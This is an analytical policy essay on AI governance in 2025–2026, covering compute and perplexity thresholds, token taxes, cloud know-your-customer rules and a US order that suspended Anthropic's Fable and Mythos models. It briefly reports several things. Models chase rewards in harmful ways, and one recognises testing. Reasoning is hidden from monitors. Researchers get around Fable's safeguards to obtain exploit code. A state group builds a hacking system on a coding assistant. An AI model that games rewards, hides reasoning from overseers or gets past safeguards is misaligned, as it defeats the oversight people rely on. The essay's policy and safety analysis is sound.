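Having a model attempt a task many times can improve its results without adding to the computing power used to train it. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because the attacker can run each exploit and see whether it succeeds. They work less well for a plan that nobody can check without carrying it out. Goemans and colleagues cite an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's much larger o3-mini on some tasks by combining many attempts.

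People also build systems that give a model tools or divide a job among several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep added a code browser and a debugger to a language model and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's coding assistant. Building such a system costs far less than training a leading model, and anyone who learns the design can copy it.

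The effect of restricted assets is harder to estimate. For example, a government could give a model secret records of software flaws, and the model's developer could not test the result. But few people have such records, so this route spreads dangerous capabilities less than the others do.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. In early 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, scored only 47 percent. Pretraining the small model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the fine-tuning added very little, so the total stayed below the general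 thresholds in Europe, California and New York.

New York's legislators anticipated this. The bill they passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, but fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples costs a tiny fraction of that.

### What compute still limits

Compute still matters. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A developer may use little compute for one training run but an enormous amount for the research behind it. The number of chips a company has is therefore a better indicator of its ability to lead the field than the FLOP used to train its latest model.

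Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. A criminal with a few dozen chips might run a capable hacking agent but couldn't run hundreds of thousands of copies, as a large cloud customer could. Better algorithms help the leaders too. If algorithms improved sixfold each year for two years, a company that can use 10^27 FLOP could train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP with the old methods. Goemans and colleagues expect rules for the most advanced models to remain useful, partly because elaborate systems gain more from a better model.

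So a compute threshold is still a reasonable guide to who will reach new capabilities first, but it poorly predicts who can reach existing ones. How much that matters depends on the harm. If defenders have had two years to fix the software flaws that a model can find, a cheaper model that can find the same flaws may do little damage. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it were expensive, and more dangerous once many people could afford it.

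A legislature could lower the threshold by a factor of six each year to keep up. But the cost of reaching it would then fall from $208 million to about $6 million in two years, and officials would have to examine many more developers, most of them harmless. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if their models are dangerous.

The problem is more serious for treaties that would use compute thresholds to stop dangerous AI. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider such thresholds technically ready to use, but think a halt may also need limits on post-training, on running existing models and on research into better algorithms. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell far enough, governments might have to monitor consumer computers, which the researchers consider much less feasible.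 In response to Kaplan's figures, backslashN worried about plans that would let developers publish new methods on the assumption that governments could monitor every cluster that could use them.

### Spending and capability tests

Regulators can set thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. The New York bill of June 2025 also required a model's training compute to have cost more than $100 million, and California uses revenue. Accountants can check both, and a threshold based on yearly research spending would include experiments that a FLOP count of the final training run leaves out. But the price of compute falls, so a fixed dollar amount buys more each year. A developer that rents chips from an affiliate could also report an artificially low price, as it could under Wyden's tax on receipts.

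Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. Testers can check whether a model can break into a practice network or help a novice grow a dangerous virus, however much compute it took to train. But they can only do this after the model has been trained, and they can miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools or more reasoning time. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, because the model's absolute limit is too hard to find.

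### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, the main stage of training. A tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the score is

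log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p.

On a test taken from OpenAI's own code, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026, scored 0.761. If OpenAI calculated these scores with natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 percent with GPT-4o to about 47 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Unlike a FLOP count, this score reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. It also doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most exams do, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

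The agreement would have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's scores fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, the next model would reach 0.70 in less than three months, and at the slower rate in about a year and a half. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that one researcher suspects the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measured it.

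Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it because it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they score 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Machine Heart adds that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a log-perplexity of 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

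In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and it might do less because developers would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

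Developers could also manipulate the perplexity score. They could change the last phase of pretraining so that a model predicts text worse, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost a company almost nothing, whereas to do badly on capability tests it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

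Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both. This seems the easiest of the problems to solve, using that correction and a shared set of test passages.

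Kaplan's most debatable objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways. He supports this by comparing four Claude models that went through post-training together. According to Machine Heart, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, so better pretraining went with better behaviour. But four models from one company are weak evidence, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has also found that models with better pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

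Larsen and colleagues would accept the limit despite its faults, as one part of a wider agreement with an independent judge. They worry most about methods that companies discover but can't yet use under the limit. If the limit ended or someone stole the methods, progress could jump. A hard cap on training compute would have the same problem, but a threshold that only triggers tests wouldn't, because developers could keep using the methods they discover.

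| Yardstick | When officials can know it | What it misses | How a developer could stay below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms and later improvements | Train more efficiently, or distil a larger model |
| Spending or revenue | When accounts are ready | Cheap but dangerous models | Underprice chips rented from an affiliate |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that testers fail to bring out | Test with weak tools or little reasoning time |
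| Perplexity | After pretraining | Reinforcement learning, tools and reasoning time | Worsen predictions in ways that later training repairs |

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Officials can get these figures only from inside a company. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit independent evaluators. Regulators would first have to find any other developers that needed evaluators, and would probably still start by looking for their chips.

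## Taxes on tokens and AI services

A token tax applies when people use a finished model, which is when developers earn their money. A count of training compute misses this use because it covers only training. In the simplest version of a token tax, the tax office does not learn what the model was used for.

### Percentages and flat charges

Most of the proposals grew out of fears of job losses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He suggested that 3 percent of the revenue companies earn from language models should go to the government for redistribution. Amodei admitted to Axios that this was against his own economic interest, The Decoder reported. By June 2026 he was writing more broadly about taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax,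 according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a flat charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Commercial AI providers would pay it, but open-source models and AI running on personal devices would be exempt, according to Digital Today. Cuban thought the charge could raise $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, Today On Chain reports. At 50 cents, raising that much would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 160,000 a day for every person in the United States. That is more text than anyone reads in a day, but AI agents working unattended might use that many tokens.

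Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on its token use, Osmonbekov reports. Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow wants to fund apprenticeships with a token tax on commercial uses of AI, according to Roll Call. US Senator Brian Schatz has drafted an excise tax on AI companies' revenue, which *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) describes as progressive and non-deductible.

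Cuban's flat charge would behave very differently from the percentage taxes because the prices of models vary so much. If a model costs p dollars per million tokens, a charge of 50 cents is equivalent to a percentage tax of

(0.50 ÷ p) × 100.

A tax of 50 cents would add 5 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 and 125 percent to the price of one that costs 40 cents for the same number of tokens. The expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one before the tax, and would cost less than 12 times as much after it. A company sorting invoices with the cheap model would have its bill more than double, while a law firm using the expensive one might not notice the tax. If competition halved the price of a model, the tax as a percentage of that price would double without any vote in Congress.

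A flat charge would suit a harm that was the same for every token, but it's hard to think of one. Large models, for example, generally use more electricity per token than small ones. The charge would also do little to deter misuse. If a fraudulent message takes 500 tokens, sending a million such messages would cost an extra $250. That is far more than the $9 a 3-cent electricity levy would add, but still a small expense for a fraudster.

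A percentage tax avoids the rate problem but requires a price, which a free chatbot doesn't have. A company that includes an AI assistant in a $30 software subscription has to decide how much of the $30 is for AI, and it has a reason to choose a low figure.

### Why token counts differ

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into fragments from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own entry, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several fragments. Each developer makes its own list, often from mostly English text, so words in other languages tend to break into more fragments.

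David Friedman raised this problem in a critique of Cuban's plan. According to The AI Daily Brief, he said that text in Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as in English, and text in some less widely used languages takes 10 to 15 times as many. A flat charge per token might therefore tax a document in one of those languages more than ten times as heavily as the same document in English.

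Developers could reduce their tax by making tokens longer. If a developer made common phrases single tokens and halved its token count, it would halve its tax while its customers used as much AI as before. Irwin and colleagues welcome this incentive because they expect better tokenizers to save energy. They are partly right, since a model generates text one token at a time and fewer tokens usually mean less computing. But the government would lose revenue even if AI displaced just as many workers.

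A flat charge could also make AI harder to oversee. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If the tax covers reasoning, developers have an incentive to train models to write less of it down. A law could exempt reasoning, but developers would then have an incentive to label more output as reasoning.

### The House bill

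On 6 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the token tax bill that Osmonbekov reported on in September. It went to two House committees and hasn't had a floor vote. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, a company would owe whichever is larger:

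2% × V or 3% × R.

V is the market value of the tokens it processes, and R is its revenue from AI services plus certain deals with related companies. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt.

The token part of the formula affects the tax only if V is more than one and a half times R. For a company that sells all its tokens at the market price, V and R are about equal, so it pays 3 percent of revenue. But a company that earns $100 million from subscriptions and also runs a popular free chatbot might process $500 million worth of tokens. It would pay $10 million instead of $3 million. In effect, the bill is a revenue tax with a minimum for companies that give AI away or sell it cheaply.

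Casar told the New York Times that the bill taxes the higher amount so that companies can't escape by redefining a token, according to extracts in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Using market value already gives some protection, because V doesn't change if a developer makes its tokens twice as long and charges twice as much for each. However, the tax office would have to estimate the market value of tokens that nobody bought.

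The rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in fields such as housing and child care. Because the rates depend on unemployment, the programme would grow when more people needed it. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and AI companies would then face higher taxes for job losses they didn't cause. If AI pushed people into worse-paid work rather than out of work, the rates might not rise.

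*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) says the bill would tax companies that deploy open-weight models, but only if they use them to cut workforce costs. To apply that rule, an official would have to find out why a company installed a model and what its staff used to do. Metering the model's use wouldn't show either, so this part of the tax is already a form of activity-based monitoring.

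### Checking the count

Irwin and colleagues have worked out the most detailed plan for enforcing a token tax. The tax would be a percentage of the price, so a 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents, and the money would go to the country where the customer is. Cloud companies that run developers' models would check the figures in up to three stages.

In the first stage, the tax office compares the developer's report with the cloud company's records, but a dishonest developer could mislead both the office and the cloud company. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, so the developer could report the lowest count. It could also bill customers for an expensive model while running a cheap one, or leave reasoning tokens, which outsiders never see, out of its report.

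Researchers have tried to estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from a question and its answer, but this requires someone's software to read both. Irwin and colleagues also suggest research into watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, and into secure areas of a chip that could confirm the count while keeping the text private. Neither method can yet reliably verify a developer's token count.

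If the first stage fails, the tax office calculates the tax from a norm based on the average number of tokens that a given kind of model uses to answer a request. The idea comes from Norway's taxation of oil. The office needs to know how many requests the developer handled and which models it used. Irwin and colleagues also want separate norms for different languages, so someone would have to record the language of each request.

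A norm limits cheating but does not end it. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request and a developer's requests use 5,000. The developer could report 1,000, pay tax on that amount and avoid 80 percent of the tax it owes. Setting the norm high, as Sweden did for nitrogen oxide producers without meters, would solve this. A norm of 6,000 tokens would give this developer a reason to prove its true count.

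The third stage requires the developer to let outside auditors examine how its model produces answers. Irwin and colleagues intend this as a last resort, because developers would have to share trade secrets. But they acknowledge that the first two stages depend on solving open problems, so a government that adopted the plan today would have to start with the third.

| Stage | Records needed | What they could reveal about use |
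|---|---|---|
| Outside check of tokens | Token counts, and for some methods the text itself | From volume alone to full conversations |
| Norm | Number of requests, type of model, language | Patterns of use |
| Inside audit | How the model produced its answers | Possibly the requests under examination |

A percentage tax on ordinary sales could avoid most of this. If a developer bills a customer $1,000 and reports $600, an auditor can find the difference by comparing invoices and bank records, without counting tokens. Token checks matter mainly for flat charges, free services and companies that run models for themselves. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that Cuban's tax could increase government surveillance of AI use. A flat charge adjusted for model and language carries more of that risk than a sales tax does.

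Even a sales tax requires knowing where the customer is and, if businesses are exempt, whether the customer is a business. Someone who uses one chatbot subscription for both work and private questions would be hard to classify without looking at the questions.

### Should businesses pay?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, classify AI taxes by what they fall on. They treat compute as productive capital, so taxing it discourages investment. Tokens count as consumption only when private users buy them, so Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax, in line with the usual objection to taxing intermediate goods.

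Under their approach, the bookkeeping company would pay no tax on the tokens it buys from the developer, and the accountant would pay none on the program. A household client might pay value-added tax on the accountant's fee, which would include the cost of the AI. A separate token tax would apply only to AI bought for private use, such as a chatbot subscription.

Korinek and Lockwood's argument rests on how AI might change the economy. In their first stage, machines take over much of people's work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The largest share of output that taxes on labour could then raise is

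(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when it is taxed. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the maximum is about 46 percent of output. If capital receives 90 percent, it falls below 10 percent.

A consumption tax would hold up better because owners of capital pay it when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on each.

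In the second stage, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes, little of which would count as human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because taking too much now leaves less to grow. In a simple model, the best annual tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent. Taxes on compute would become more useful at this stage.

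This is an argument for taxing consumption in general. Korinek and Lockwood advise governments today to tax most consumer goods at the same rate, though they think different rates for different goods may become more useful as labour matters less. Their analysis therefore supports an ordinary sales tax on chatbot subscriptions now, but gives little support for an extra 10 percent tax on AI.

The politicians and executives mostly want something else, as the table shows.

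| Proposal | Rate | Business use |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from models | Taxed |
| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Taxed through providers |
| Weinberg | 10% of token use | Taxed |
| McMorrow | Not specified | The only use taxed |
| House bill | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Taxed |
| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of the price | Exempt |
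| Korinek and Lockwood | The usual consumption tax | Exempt |

Irwin and colleagues' plan exempts businesses from the token tax, even though businesses decide whether to replace workers. That is hard to reconcile with their justification of the tax, which is partly to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. They also worry that companies will avoid the tax by running open-weight models internally, but companies that use the models only for their own work would be exempt anyway.

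### Steering technology towards workers

The economic case for taxing business use of AI depends on changing what companies do with it. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when a government should favour technologies that increase demand for workers. Suppose a new program raises its owners' income by $100 and cuts wages by $80, for a net gain of $20. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the workers as to the owners, the workers' loss is equivalent to $160 for the owners, and the program does more harm than good.

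A government that could transfer $80 to the workers at a cost of less than $20 should allow the program and compensate them. If it can't, discouraging the program may be better. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore find that steering is worth more when social safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering rises at first, but beyond a certain point it falls, and the government does better by redistributing income.

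A token tax is a poor way to steer AI use because it falls on AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. In a 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz contrast navigation software, which lets people who don't know a city work there as drivers, with self-driving cars, which may replace drivers altogether. They suggest lowering taxes on labour as one of the most natural ways to help workers. This wouldn't require measuring AI use.

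Bill Gates, who also supports a token tax, argues that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Suppose a US company employs someone on a salary of $60,000. The employer pays half of the 15.3 percent payroll tax, so the worker costs the company $64,590. If AI could do the job for $63,000, the company would save $1,590 by switching, even though the AI costs more than the salary. A 3 percent tax would raise the cost of the AI by $1,890 to $64,890, and the company would keep the worker.

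The same tax wouldn't save the worker's job if the AI costs $6,000. It would add $180, while the company would save more than $58,000 by replacing the worker. To save the job, the tax would have to be nearly ten times the price of the AI. The proposed rates could therefore prevent some automation that barely saves companies money, which is also the automation that benefits society least, but they wouldn't prevent the mass unemployment that Amodei and Casar fear.

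### Revenue and the alternatives

These taxes wouldn't replace much lost revenue either. The government would lose $9,180 in payroll taxes on the $60,000 salary, plus income tax, and collect only $180 in tax on the AI. Cuban's $10 billion would be about 0.2 percent of federal revenue, which is roughly $5 trillion a year. Amodei's 3 percent tax would raise the same amount only if models brought in more than $330 billion a year.

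Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports a similar conclusion from Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, who warn that a tax on AI would slow its adoption without necessarily raising enough to deal with the national debt. They would rather reform capital taxation as a whole, because income from capital is already taxed more lightly than income from work. The Tax Foundation also prefers to tax the profits that result from using AI. If the company in the example kept its whole saving as profit, the 21 percent federal corporate tax would take about $12,000, far more than the token tax.

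Casar replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from an AI tax would grow as companies automated more work. Competition could also force a company to pass its savings on to customers, leaving little profit to tax. Multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries, a problem that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants to address directly. Casar has a point about the tax base, but at a rate of 2 or 3 percent, the base would have to grow enormously before the tax raised much revenue. Casar's stronger practical argument, from an American Prospect article, is that AI companies already measure usage to bill their largest customers.

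Another objection is that any tax on AI will slow its spread. As AI becomes cheaper, people find more uses for it, and a tax would discourage some of those uses. Irwin and colleagues would wait until AI was producing exceptional growth and profits, and would exempt companies with revenue below a threshold. The House bill starts at low rates for much the same reason. Anthropic would also wait, and its June 2026 policy framework reserves new tax bases for unprecedented unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*.

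Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, like ITIF, is concerned about investment moving abroad, in his case if governments block data centres. He would begin by ending the industry's subsidies. This objection applies less to a token tax based on the customer's location, the approach Avi-Yonah favours for AI taxes, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving their servers. Luckey's complaint that Cuban's plan would put American companies at a disadvantage would be justified if foreign providers didn't have to pay. A tax on all sales to American users would treat American and foreign providers alike, if the government could collect it from companies with no offices in the country.

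Taxing by location would also give revenue to countries that use AI but have no large developers of their own. The United States might retaliate, since it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that several countries adopt the tax together, because a market the size of the European Union would be harder to pressure than a small country.

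## Identity checks on cloud customers and model users

A government only needs to know which country each customer is in to tax AI where people use it, but it needs to know who the customer is to keep AI away from a foreign army or a known fraudster. A company can check a customer's identity when they rent computing power or sign up to use a finished model. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, because doing so costs tens of millions of dollars, while hundreds of millions of people use finished models, many for free.

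### Renting computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checking the largest cloud customers. Egan and Heim see an advantage over chip controls, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall a chip once it has been exported.

The provider would record the customer's registration, directors and owners, including anyone holding at least 25 percent of the company, and check them against government registries. It would also ask what the computing was for. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because their funding was unclear or they wanted far more compute than leading models need. The government could then order the provider to stop serving them.

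These duties would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached by 2023.

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already have most of the figures they need to apply a threshold:

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, with the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier training example. The total is

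10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the customer would cross a threshold set at that level on day 58. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which would come on days 29 and 47. The provider would probably know much sooner, because the order would cost about $65 million at $3 per chip-hour, and customers negotiate orders of that size with a sales team.

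Utilisation is the hardest figure to check, as it would be for a tax on FLOP. At 25 percent utilisation, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold. A regulator could prevent disputes by assuming the same rate for everyone. The total also includes experiments, and Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run. Some customers would therefore cross the threshold even though their training run alone would not.

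A customer could also stay under the threshold by using two providers. If it trained for 45 days with one and then moved the unfinished model to the other, each would count about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and neither would have to check anything. The providers would discover the true total only by comparing records, and they would need to compare owners as well as names because the customer might have registered a different company with each.

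Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that let providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. They also want official guidance on antitrust law, which may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They hoped to expose shell companies using a federal rule that required companies to report their true owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers now have less information to check customers' answers against.

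Egan and Heim would consider requiring developers that own their data centres to keep similar records of their own computing, but they leave the details to later work.

### The proposals in Washington

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, whose text appears in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It had no compute threshold for identity checks. The rule would have required US cloud providers to find out whether each customer was American, even for a free trial. It would also have required them to verify foreign customers before opening an account, collect their addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

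The rule would also have required providers to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the dates and the type of chip. Commerce left the definition of such a model to later rules. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. For the $65 million order above, the maximum would have been $130 million.

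Providers could avoid the identity checks if Commerce approved their system for detecting and preventing abuse, so the department was willing to accept monitoring of customers' activity instead.

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. The rule relied partly on the Biden order that President Trump later revoked, but also on a 2021 order from Trump's first term, so a lack of legal authority doesn't fully explain the delay.

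Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted a shorter bill in January 2026, the US House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify all foreign customers. If a customer had links to certain foreign entities, a category the bill takes from the tax code, the company would have to tell the intelligence agencies and the US cybersecurity agency.

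The bill's title refers to training AI models, but its requirements cover any use of rented computing and set no threshold. Commerce would have to ban a customer only after finding that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company training a large model for ordinary business would therefore go on a list but could keep its account. Commerce would also have to report each year what percentage of these customers had "malicious intent", although identity checks alone can't establish intent.

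| Proposal | Who must prove their identity | What the provider reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customers near or above a compute threshold | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Research proposal |
| Commerce rule | All foreign customers, unless the provider is exempt | Large training runs by foreign customers | Proposed in 2024; apparently never finalised |
| House bill | All foreign customers | Customers linked to specified foreign entities | Draft of January 2026 |

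In 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still described the lack of oversight of cloud computing as a glaring gap. That November, the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, issued a chip rule that partly fills this gap. The rule covers only customers that use large amounts of computing power, and its requirements concern their nationality rather than their conduct.

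### Vetting the users of a model

Leading developers began checking some of their users before any law required it. In 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its advanced models through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets verified security specialists do work that OpenAI's safeguards might otherwise block.

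Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026 so that it could ask users to prove their age or identity "in certain circumstances", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. It controls access to its most capable model more strictly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

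Vetting suits a model like Mythos because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or from a criminal. A developer can investigate 100 organisations thoroughly, but not 100 million people. Vetting disadvantages honest users without the right connections, such as an independent researcher who has found a flaw in hospital software. It also doesn't establish that every employee of a vetted organisation is trustworthy.

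The government may learn who has access to a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the US government asked it to limit initial access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials and described the arrangement as a "short-term step".

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government could test advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government a look at its new models before releasing them on 9 June.

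The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. It later tested eight other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that finding is right, barring foreigners from Fable would not have kept this ability from them.

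At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

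The shutdown affected users whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

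On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos licence requirement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. The government already had a list of trusted organisations, so it could reopen Mythos before Fable.

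Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government was concerned about what people could do with Fable, and the new classifier addressed that for users of every nationality.

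In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, defended the restrictions before Congress as a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). Such standards would have helped in June, when neither Anthropic nor its customers could have predicted what would trigger an order.

### Is using a model an export?

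The order relied on export law, which raised the question of whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Canada sends Fable a question and receives an answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

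US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This rule could explain how the order reached foreign nationals living in the United States, but it applies only if the technology has been released to them.

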